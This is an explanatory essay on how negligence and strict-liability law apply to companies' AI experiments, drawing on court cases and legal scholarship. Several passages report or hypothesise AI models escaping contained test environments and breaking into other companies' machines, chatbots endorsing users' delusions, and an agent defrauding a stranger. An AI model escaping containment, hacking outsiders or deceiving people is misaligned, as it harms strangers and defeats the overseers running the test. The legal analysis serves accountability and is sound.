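# When AI experiments by companies are negligent: the legal and ethical test and the documented cases

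## What negligence is and what counts as an AI experiment

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes damage to someone who was entitled to that care. It is a tort, a civil wrong for which the person harmed can sue, usually for money. Most negligence cases arise from ordinary accidents such as car crashes, falls and botched operations, but the same rules apply when a company tries out an AI system whose behaviour is not yet well understood, whether in its laboratory, on a public road or on its users. It is still fairly unclear how courts will apply the rules to these experiments. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that American courts began handling the first large batch of tort suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, only in the last few years.

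### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A person who sues for negligence (the claimant, or plaintiff in the US) usually has to prove four things. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) illustrates negligence with a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road. Suppose this motorist hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing and breaks her leg.

She must first show a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in her position. She can show this easily because drivers owe that duty to pedestrians and other drivers, including strangers. A bystander who saw the accident would generally owe her no duty to help, because the law does not usually require people to rescue strangers.

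The next element is breach, which means that the motorist took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. The standard is objective, so it is the same for a newly licensed teenager as for a professional racing driver (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). But running a risk is not in itself a breach. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not negligent, whereas speeding at night down a winding residential road may well be. Courts weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of the missing precaution, and putting a phone away is no burden. The Hand formula expresses this comparison as arithmetic.

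Causation has two parts. First, the injury must be one that would not have happened but for the breach. If the woman stepped out from behind a parked van so late that an attentive driver would have hit her too, her claim fails because the phone made no difference. Second, the breach must be a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm that the defendant is legally responsible for it. The driver's breach is a proximate cause of her broken leg, but almost certainly not of a fire that starts in her empty flat while she is in hospital, because defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.

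Last, the claimant must have suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, typically bodily injury or damage to property. Courts are much less willing to compensate distress alone, or lost profits that don't result from physical injury. If the car narrowly misses the woman, she has no claim, though the driver may get a traffic fine.

She has to prove all of this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. She does not have to show that the motorist meant any harm. If the motorist was driving a company car on company business, she can also sue the employer, which is the usual way to sue a company for negligence. With an AI company, Choi writes, the question would be how carefully its people designed, tested, deployed and maintained the system. Because a negligence claim requires damage, nobody can bring one over even a very careless laboratory test if, by luck,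 it harms no one outside the laboratory.

### Neighbouring kinds of liability

Strict liability makes defendants pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. In US law it applies to abnormally dangerous activities, which remain highly risky even when done carefully. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the examples of keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. If a store of dynamite had blown up and broken the woman's leg, she would not need to show that its owner had done anything wrong.

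Product liability applies to sellers of defective goods. If the car hit her because its brakes were defective, she could sue the carmaker, and in principle she would have to prove the defect but not the carelessness behind it. American courts began moving to this strict form in the 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). Choi finds that notions of reasonableness govern most of the field again, so "strict" now overstates it somewhat. It is also unsettled whether software is a product, so claimants' lawyers plead both theories. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, for example, the parents of the late Adam Raine list both strict product liability and negligence.

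Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, without intent to harm. Some courts describe it as a failure to use even slight care. A driver who texted for a mile through a school zone might qualify. Gross negligence can support punitive damages (money awarded to punish, on top of compensation), and many courts will not enforce a signed waiver of liability for it.

The state prosecutes criminal negligence. The prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt and generally has to show a gross deviation from ordinary care, so a lapse that is enough for damages in a civil case may fall well short of a crime. The best-known form in English law is gross negligence manslaughter.

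### Where the duty comes from

In the nineteenth century, a manufacturer could usually defeat an injured user's claim by showing that the user had bought the product from someone else. New York's highest court removed that defence in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown from it when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it properly. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that if a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, its manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use it, even if it has no contract with them.

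The counterpart in English law is *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a Scottish case appealed to the House of Lords. May Donoghue said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer that a friend had bought her, from an opaque bottle with a decomposed snail in it. Lord Atkin reasoned that people must take care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone an act affects so closely and directly that the person acting ought to have them in mind. The Lords decided only that her claim could go ahead if her story was true. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether there had been a snail in the bottle.

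A very broad duty grew out of such cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues say a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and they see no reason to exempt AI developers. Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present.

Each American state has its own negligence law, mostly made by judges. In Florida, someone has a duty of care whenever their activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others. Arizona's courts don't consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, and in *Quiroz v. ALCOA Inc*, the Arizona Supreme Court declined to adopt the broader framework proposed by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. A claim over the same AI experiment could therefore succeed in one state and fail in another.

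In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement titled *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*. It concludes that existing law can resolve most disputes about AI harm, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*, 2026). The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement does not bind any court.

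### Four kinds of AI experiment

An AI experiment is any trial of an AI system whose behaviour is not yet well known. Negligence law has no special category for such experiments, so they face the same test as a motorist. But they differ in who gets hurt if something goes wrong and whether that person agreed to the risk. Agreement matters in law as well as in ethics. Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, some courts narrow or remove the duty of care towards a person who voluntarily took part in a risky activity.

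Developers run internal capability evaluations to learn what a model can do, often with some of its safeguards switched off, because a model's refusal to do a task reveals little about whether it could. The company bears nearly all of the risk while containment holds, but if containment fails, the victims are outsiders who neither knew about the test nor agreed to it. van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a sophisticated computer worm, which then escapes through a hole in the company's defences and damages millions of machines. They think the company would plausibly be liable in negligence. Product liability would fit poorly because the company has not sold anything.

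Trials in public places are the most visible kind of AI experiment, and self-driving cars are the main example. The safety driver and any passengers have given some form of consent, though perhaps based on the company's own assurances, but pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists have given none. A state permit allows the company to use the road, but it does not amount to consent from the people on it.

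A/B tests are far less conspicuous. The company divides its users at random, gives each group a slightly different version of a product and compares what they do. For example, it might give one group a more flattering chatbot to see whether those users come back more often. The users bear the risk, and most do not know that there is a test. They will have accepted terms of service that may mention research in general terms, but this falls well short of informed consent, which requires knowing a study's purpose and risks. The likely harms, such as distress or dependence, are also the ones that courts are most reluctant to compensate in negligence cases.

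It is debatable whether releasing a product whose behaviour is poorly known counts as an experiment. If a company cannot tell beforehand how its chatbot will respond to a suicidal teenager or a delusional adult, it will find out from its customers, even if it calls the release a launch. Those customers chose the product, but they may not have known the danger, and a child's agreement carries little legal weight. The product can also harm people who never chose it. Ramakrishnan discusses a chatbot that endorses a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, after which he kills her, and cites a pending suit against OpenAI that makes similar allegations.

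These kinds of experiment overlap. For example, an internal evaluation on a computer connected to the internet is effectively a trial in a public place.

### From allegation to verdict

Calling an experiment clearly negligent is hard to justify. Whether care was reasonable is a judgement, normally made by a jury, and Choi observes that the standard works less well where practitioners disagree deeply about good practice, as software developers long have. Public information about an incident also often comes from people with a stake in it. The phrase is therefore best kept for conduct that was careless under any mainstream reading of the test, and whose facts the company has admitted, an official body has found or nobody seriously disputes.

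An allegation is one side's account. In October, for example, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, announced three new suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The announcement shows that the families made the accusation in court, but not that the accusation is true.

The defendant may then file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before anyone has tested the evidence. The judge must take the facts in the complaint as true and decide only whether they plausibly amount to a legal wrong. The best-known AI example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. The negligence claim survived, but a claim for intentional infliction of emotional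 distress did not. The court ruled on the law without deciding whether the alleged facts were true. The judge noted that discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) might disprove one allegation, about Google's access to user data. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor, warned that interim wins like this one could turn out to be false hope for claimants.

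*Garcia* never went to trial. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle it and similar suits on undisclosed terms, with no admission of liability in the filings. A settlement does not show whether a claim was strong, because companies settle strong claims to avoid a verdict and weak ones to avoid the expense and publicity. A shortage of verdicts against an industry is also poor evidence that it has been careful, since, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, the vast majority of viable tort claims settle.

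Accident investigators and regulators can examine evidence that the public never sees, so their official findings are good authority on what happened, but they do not always address fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board looks for the probable cause of a crash to prevent future ones, and federal law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. A finding that a company broke a safety rule bears more directly on fault, because under the doctrine of negligence per se a court may treat the violation itself as the breach of duty.

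A company's admission is strong evidence of the facts it concedes, because companies rarely invent facts against themselves, though they do choose which facts to disclose. The company usually doesn't concede that it was negligent. A developer can admit that it set up a test wrongly and still maintain that a reasonable developer might have made the same mistake. A later fix is not an admission either. Futurism reported that Character.AI pointed to new safety measures after the *Garcia* suit, but the US federal rules of evidence bar claimants from using such measures to prove negligence, so that defendants aren't discouraged from taking them.

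Only a verdict settles all four elements of negligence after both sides have presented their evidence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported. The award was $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). However, the case concerned social media and a young woman's depression and anxiety, and the verdict does not bind other juries.

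Verdicts can also be appealed. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system hit two people beside a parked car, and awarded about $243 million against the company. The trial judge let the verdict stand, as Claims Journal reported in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page for *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups led by the Chamber were asking a federal appeals court in July 2026, more than seven years after the crash, to throw out the verdict. Their objections concerned product liability law and the size of the punitive award.

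## The view that ordinary negligence law is the right test

Most legal scholars who have written about AI and tort law want to replace negligence or add stricter rules on top of it. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks this is largely a mistake. Much of their work predates foundation models and concerns narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A foundation model can teach, write software, sell things or attack a network, and it can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. He thinks such a wide range of dangers calls for tort law's most general rule, the duty to take reasonable care. He calls this a qualified defence. He would extend both the harms negligence law covers and the ways claimants can prove fault, and he does not think lawsuits can replace regulation.

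### Harm without a sale

Product liability fits badly when a company has not sold or distributed its model, as with the escaped computer worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagine. Ramakrishnan describes four other such situations. An employee might steal poorly guarded model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and use the model to kill people. A foreign power might intercept the weights on their way to a government agency for classified safety testing. A company might give a copy to an outside tester without checking whether the tester's staff can be trusted. Or a company might keep its model in-house but use it as a sales agent on public message boards, where it confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother and the stranger attacks the brother. The company has not sold the model in any of these cases, but it can still owe a duty of care to the people who get hurt.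 As a real example of this kind of harm, Ramakrishnan cites an OpenAI model that escaped from a contained test environment in 2026 and hacked another company.

Courts sometimes excuse a defendant because a criminal did the harm, which may make the theft case look like the weakest. They are less willing to do so when someone steals a dangerous thing from the defendant and the resulting harm is severe and highly foreseeable. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), for example, Florida's highest court recognised that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing with it.

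Open release, where a company publishes the weights for anyone to download, is a borderline case for product liability. It arguably applies if the company released the model for commercial advantage, and almost certainly does not otherwise. A teenager who harmed himself after talking to a badly tested open model could therefore win or lose a product claim depending on why the company published it, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model was. In a negligence claim, he could simply argue that the company should have tested the model better.

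Even after a sale, Ramakrishnan worries that jurors in a product liability case will focus on the wrong thing. Under California's standard instruction on defective design, they weigh the product's risks against its benefits and consider the cost and feasibility of an alternative design. But nobody designs most of a model's behaviour. Training finds the weights by automated trial and error, and the complaint is often that the company did too little testing to discover what it had made. Under the negligence instruction, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted, which covers testing directly. This argument is strong for AI experiments, because an experiment is a procedure and may not involve a finished product.

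Product liability also developed to protect consumers, and it can leave strangers unprotected. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by someone injured when a third party turned fertiliser into a weapon, because the claimant could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. People injured by an escaped model would be in a similar position, since they never bought the model and had no expectations of it. Ramakrishnan is still open to courts adding product liability to negligence, but his main point is that product liability would not be enough on its own.

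### Weighing the benefits to others

Companies rarely profit from all the good their products do. Ramakrishnan argues that if they must still pay for all the harm, they will hold back things that do more good than harm. He imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often. If it has to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified, its interest roughly matches the public's.

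Some supporters of strict liability reply that governments could charge companies for all the harm and subsidise the benefits separately. He answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing the dosage question. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and he doubts that any legislature will create one soon or that officials could run it well.

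The argument is convincing for released chatbots but weaker for experiments. A capability evaluation can produce safety knowledge that helps everyone, and a court could reasonably count that in the company's favour, but an A/B test of whether flattery brings users back mostly benefits the company. Even a very valuable evaluation does not excuse the company for skipping a precaution if it could have learned just as much with the precaution in place.

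Critics also say that negligence only concerns how carefully someone carries out an activity, so a company could run an intolerably dangerous experiment with great care and escape liability. Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held similarly in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges do reject some claims that it was negligent to do an activity at all. Few would let a jury blame a driver for taking the scenic route, for example, because society accepts that risk. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be as lenient towards a company that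 released a dangerous model because it could not make the model safe, which seems plausible but is a prediction.

He also thinks negligence works better than strict liability when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. In his example, a company with $5 billion in assets runs a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage. It can cut the risk to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. Since the company cannot lose more than $5 billion, under strict liability it would prefer the cheapest option, which has an expected cost of $60 million ($10 million plus 1% of $5 billion). The middle option would cost $75 million and the safest $205 million. Under negligence, if a court would accept the middle option as reasonable care, the company avoids liability by choosing it and pays only $50 million.

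Ramakrishnan says the negligence rule also encourages the company to adopt the safest option, but on these figures the incentive is too weak. The safest option would cost $150 million more than the middle one and prevent another $800 million of expected damage, so society should want the company to choose it. But if the court required it, the company would still do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. In his conclusion, Ramakrishnan accepts more generally that tort liability cannot adequately deter harms too large for a developer to pay for.

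### Judging the people who build and test

Choi also favours negligence, but mainly because it puts human decisions under scrutiny. He complains that most approaches to AI accountability concentrate on the technology. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sorts models partly by how much computing power went into training them, and product liability focuses on unsafe features. Both make it easier for engineers to dissociate themselves from the harm they cause.

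He describes what the law would expect of a reasonable AI modeller. A modeller, whether an unpaid hobbyist or a paid expert, could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but would not have to apply cutting-edge research that few people have adopted. Following industry practice would help a developer's case but would not settle it, because an entire industry can be too lax.

Choi then suggests that AI might be better suited to the version of negligence applied to doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an established custom of their profession. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school meets this standard even if most colleagues disagree. He thinks the standard would leave room for different approaches while the field is changing quickly. Experts would have to testify about the custom, and obviously unacceptable practices would still lead to liability.

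A test based on industry custom seems less suitable for experiments at the frontier, where only a handful of companies may run a given kind of test. If they all followed the same bad practice, it would be the custom and so would count as due care. The ordinary standard of reasonable care avoids that problem, and courts applying it can still use industry practice as evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as a strong sign of negligence.

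Companies may face a negligence test whatever scholars recommend. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is harder while AI safety norms are still forming, but Calo thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

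Computer security is a mixed precedent, though. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) writes that negligence law has never dealt well with software vulnerabilities. But Choi notes that data breaches have become a notable exception to the rule against compensating purely economic losses, which suggests that judges can adapt when a new kind of harm becomes common.

### Widening the duty to economic and emotional harm

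The largest weakness in the case for ordinary negligence is that it often doesn't compensate people whose harm is purely financial or emotional. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding a stranger. The developer may have been careless, but the stranger has lost only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to compensate a lender who had relied on a carelessly prepared audit, because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps remedial black holes. He argues that the defrauded stranger would lose for the same reason, as would a child whom a chatbot drew into sexual conversations, if the child suffered severe distress but no physical injury.

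One of his less dramatic examples is probably the most important for AI experiments. A model repeatedly gets into another company's database and damages nothing, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the intrusion and protect itself. The intrusion might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, if the model counted as an agent capable of breaking the law. He reads current tort law as offering no remedy. A badly contained capability evaluation could easily cause this kind of loss.

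Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have a duty to take reasonable care not to create and release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. A claimant would still need to show that the developer had been careless. The duty is this narrow because a general duty not to cause distress or financial loss would go too far. Users who had grown attached to a chatbot could sue when its developer retired it, and a programming teacher might be liable for a student's online fraud.

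He gives several reasons for singling out developers. Many have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. They are also more closely connected to it than an employer is to an employee's wrongdoing, because they made the agent and its dispositions. The nearest precedent he offers is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had defrauded an outsider. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known of the risk. A dissenting judge thought the usual rule on economic loss should have barred the claim.

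This would be new law, though judges have taken comparable steps before, as when they created the privacy torts. It therefore qualifies the claim that existing negligence law is enough. The new duty would also leave out many harms from A/B tests. A company whose experiment made users anxious or dependent would be liable under it only if the company's chatbot had behaved much as a human wrongdoer would.

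### Errors that nobody could anticipate

Selbst raises a more basic objection. People are negligent only if they could have avoided the harm by making a better decision. But many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot see, so a doctor who receives a surprising recommendation often cannot tell whether it is a mistake or a real insight. If the tool is wrong and the patient suffers, the doctor may still have acted reasonably, in which case the patient's negligence claim fails. The tool might reduce injuries overall and still leave the remaining victims without compensation. With most technologies, courts gradually learn what counts as careful use. Selbst fears that corporate secrecy and the speed of AI development could prevent this, and he thinks the law may at a minimum have to require AI that people can inspect and interpret.

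His argument is about people who use AI tools, and it is much weaker when applied to developers. A doctor sees one recommendation at a time, but the developer can run the tool on thousands of past cases and measure how often it is wrong. The developer may therefore be able to predict the error rate even if nobody could have predicted a particular error. Choi writes that the precise manner of an injury is unimportant if its general nature was foreseeable, and that a developer whose system really is unpredictable is probably still responsible for releasing it without proper controls.

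Courts can also judge a developer without understanding how its model works internally. Ramakrishnan observes that in ordinary cases about car design, they look at the manufacturer's policies, release decisions and overall fatality rate. He found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim over its model's dangerous behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In its answer in *Raine*, for example, OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly before release. Such suits are still few, but this suggests that the dispute will often be about the quality of the testing, which courts already assess in negligence cases.

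A company running an experiment has an especially weak argument that a failure surprised it, because it runs the trial to find out how the system will behave. It may still fairly argue that it could not have foreseen the particular failure. Selbst argues that self-driving cars can meet endlessly many situations on the road, so it would be unreasonable to decide with hindsight that the programmers should have anticipated the one that led to a crash.

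The objection applies most directly to employees who supervise a system during a trial, such as the safety driver in a test car or an analyst who reviews an automated monitor's alerts. They are users in Selbst's sense, and he points out that people react slowly and have limited attention when they work with machines. An employee who misses a warning may therefore be blameless, but the company may still be at fault for relying on that employee as its main safeguard, because it could have anticipated those limits when it planned the trial.

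## The view that AI experiments need a stricter rule

Even a careful experiment usually leaves some risk. If that risk leads to harm, the victims bear the losses under negligence law, which is hard to defend when they are strangers who neither agreed to the experiment nor stood to gain from it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, argues that frontier AI development should be subject to strict liability, the rule that applies to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

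Strict liability could also affect how many experiments a company runs. Even a well-designed test may have a small chance of harming outsiders. A company that is careful every time may owe nothing under negligence law, even if it runs the test a thousand times and exposes outsiders to far more risk than a single run would. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for all the harm, so it would have a reason to ask whether it needs a thousand runs.

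Under a stricter rule, victims would also not have to prove that the company was careless. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, counts the need for this proof as one of two main gaps in current law. The company holds most of the evidence and may prefer not to create more. Ramakrishnan defends the negligence rule, but he accepts that a company investigating its product's dangers also creates a record that it knew about them. A company that had to pay compensation whether or not it was careless would benefit less from ignorance, though knowing about the risk could still expose it to punitive damages.

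Weil goes further in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, arguing that some failures come from emergent behaviours "that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court cannot name any precaution the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies, as he usually does, that going ahead at all can be careless, but that reply depends on judges extending older precedents to AI.

### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

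American judges can already impose strict liability by classing an activity as abnormally dangerous. Many of them follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings
- (b) a likelihood that the harm will be great
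- (c) an inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
- (d) the extent to which the activity is not in common usage
- (e) the unsuitability of the place where it happens
- (f) the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A serious risk that care cannot remove does not automatically lead to strict liability. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, Justice Pearson stressed that liability does not depend on the first three factors alone.

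The classic example is *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and had to pay for the vegetables that a crowd trampled while trying to help him. Judge Richard Posner went through the case factor by factor in *Indiana Harbor* (1990), as Sykes recounts in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (2007). Posner noted that ballooning could have killed people in the crowd, and that nobody yet knew how to do it safely. Few people did it, and the balloonist was flying for recreation over a crowded city.

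Posner suggested starting with factor (c). If people can avoid accidents by being careful, negligence law is enough. If they can't, strict liability gives them a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it.

In *Indiana Harbor*, a railway tank car leaked four thousand gallons of a toxic, flammable chemical at a rail yard near Chicago. About three thousand residents had to leave, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. The trial judge held the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical strictly liable. Posner's court reversed the decision because carelessness had caused the leak and the danger from a well-maintained tank car was negligible. Sykes thinks the outcome was sensible but doubts the logic of the six factors. Two courts applied them to the same leak and disagreed, so it is hard to predict how a court will weigh them.

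Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* sets out the shorter test in the Restatement (Third). An activity is subject to strict liability if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The liability covers only physical harm, which includes damage to property.

### Applying the test to a model that can hack

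Suppose a company wants to know how well its new model can hack. It switches off the model's refusals and tells it to break into practice machines. The test runs on servers that can reach the internet.

Factor (a) concerns harm to people, land and belongings. There is clearly some risk that the model will break into other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did during a test in July 2026, but if it only copies data, it may not cause harm of that kind. Factor (b) concerns how great the harm is likely to be, which depends on what the model can do. Ramakrishnan considers a model that could attack critical infrastructure by itself, killing thousands of people or causing billions of dollars of damage. The likely harm is much smaller if the model can only find flaws in simple code.

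Factor (c) is probably the most important. If the company could have learned just as much on machines with no outside connection, an escape resembles the leaking tank car, and negligence law can deal with it. The case for strict liability is stronger if the model has to be online for the test to be informative, or if it is skilled enough to find unknown flaws in the software that contains it. In either situation, reasonable care might not have prevented the escape.

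Few companies run such tests today, which favours strict liability under factor (d). The trial judge in *Indiana Harbor* looked at how many people take part in an activity, and frequent tests by a handful of laboratories would still be uncommon on that approach. But the tests could become more common. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread, and cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If testing such models became common usage, the Third Restatement would rule out strict liability, even if each test were as dangerous as before.

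Under factor (e), connecting a test to the internet is the nearest equivalent to flying a balloon over a city, because it puts many strangers within reach. Posner thought it unrealistic to route all hazardous chemicals around Chicago, because the railway lines met in big cities, but disconnecting a computer is usually much easier. The easier it is to disconnect, though, the more the accident looks like ordinary carelessness, so a claimant who does well on factor (e) may do badly on factor (c).

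Under factor (f), a court would probably value the test more highly than recreational ballooning, because the test can show what safeguards a model needs before release. The test would have less value if a company ran it mainly to advertise a high score.

A court would therefore probably refuse to impose strict liability for a test that the company could have sealed off. The decision would be much harder if the test involved a highly capable model that had to be online. Under the Third Restatement, a strict liability claim would also fail if the break-in caused only expense and the loss of confidential data.

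Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, is more confident that the doctrine should apply ("ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous). According to Porcaro, developers themselves say that their models are getting better at exploiting security flaws and that guardrails will always be imperfect, so advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He suggests making the model's user and the company hosting it jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Under the doctrine, judges and juries would no longer have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide how much care was reasonable.

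OpenAI ran the July test, Porcaro's main example, with few safeguards, so the break-ins are poor evidence of how much risk would have remained with good ones. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm, not to financial loss or stolen data. He thinks courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects, or that state legislatures could act instead.

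### Charging for catastrophes in advance

Strict liability does little to deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes collecting the money earlier. When a company causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company had risked.

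For example, suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs an experiment that has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion. The possible catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected harm but only $500,000 to what the company can expect to pay, because the company can't lose more than $50 billion. To make up the missing $99.5 million, a court would have to award $9.95 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 1% chance of happening.

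That award would be almost a hundred times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Courts also generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to others, but a company could owe them under Weil's scheme without such conduct. Weil sees this limit on punitive damages as the second gap in current law. He describes his proposals as much more controversial than his account of the existing rules.

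Weil would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They might be appropriate for an escape from a test environment, because better containment would also help prevent worse escapes, but probably not for a chatbot's mistake about a recipe. He worries that without this condition, companies could work to eliminate small accidents that serve as warnings and leave the risk of catastrophe almost unchanged. Even with this condition, the extra damages can deter a catastrophe only if there is a fair chance that a smaller, related accident will happen first. He would also require liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

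### Changing foreseeability and the burden of proof

Two other proposals would help victims or prosecutors without abandoning the reasonable care standard. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) worries that a developer could defeat a negligence claim by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what its AI agent would do. Abungu attributes this unpredictability to developers' "abstraction choices", in which they specify a system's inputs and outputs and let training determine the rest. Developers also prefer large neural networks to more transparent methods, such as decision trees, because the networks perform better. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them use the resulting opacity as a defence.

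The proposed change concerns only the duty of care, and its effect would vary by state. Oregon's courts already effectively presume foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, so nothing would change there. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would let them do so only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. New York's courts, which now look closely at the facts of each case, would instead treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent as foreseeable.

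Abungu imagines a hospital agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer says nobody could have anticipated this particular interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. In a state like New York, that argument might end the case before it reached a jury. Under the new rule, the family would get past this stage but would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness was a proximate cause of the death.

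The argument about design choices is somewhat overstated. No decision tree could do the work of a modern AI agent, so a developer that wants to build an agent often has to accept an opaque system. The argument is still a good reply to a developer that knew its system was unpredictable and wants to be excused for that reason. The reform covers only personal injury, so it would not help a company whose computers an agent had hacked.

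In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes a new crime. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

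Slabe models his proposal on the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud, created by the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A large organisation commits this offence when someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless the organisation can prove on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable prevention procedures. The burden of proof falls on the organisation because it has the evidence. Slabe calls his version a negligence offence in substance, with the burden reversed.

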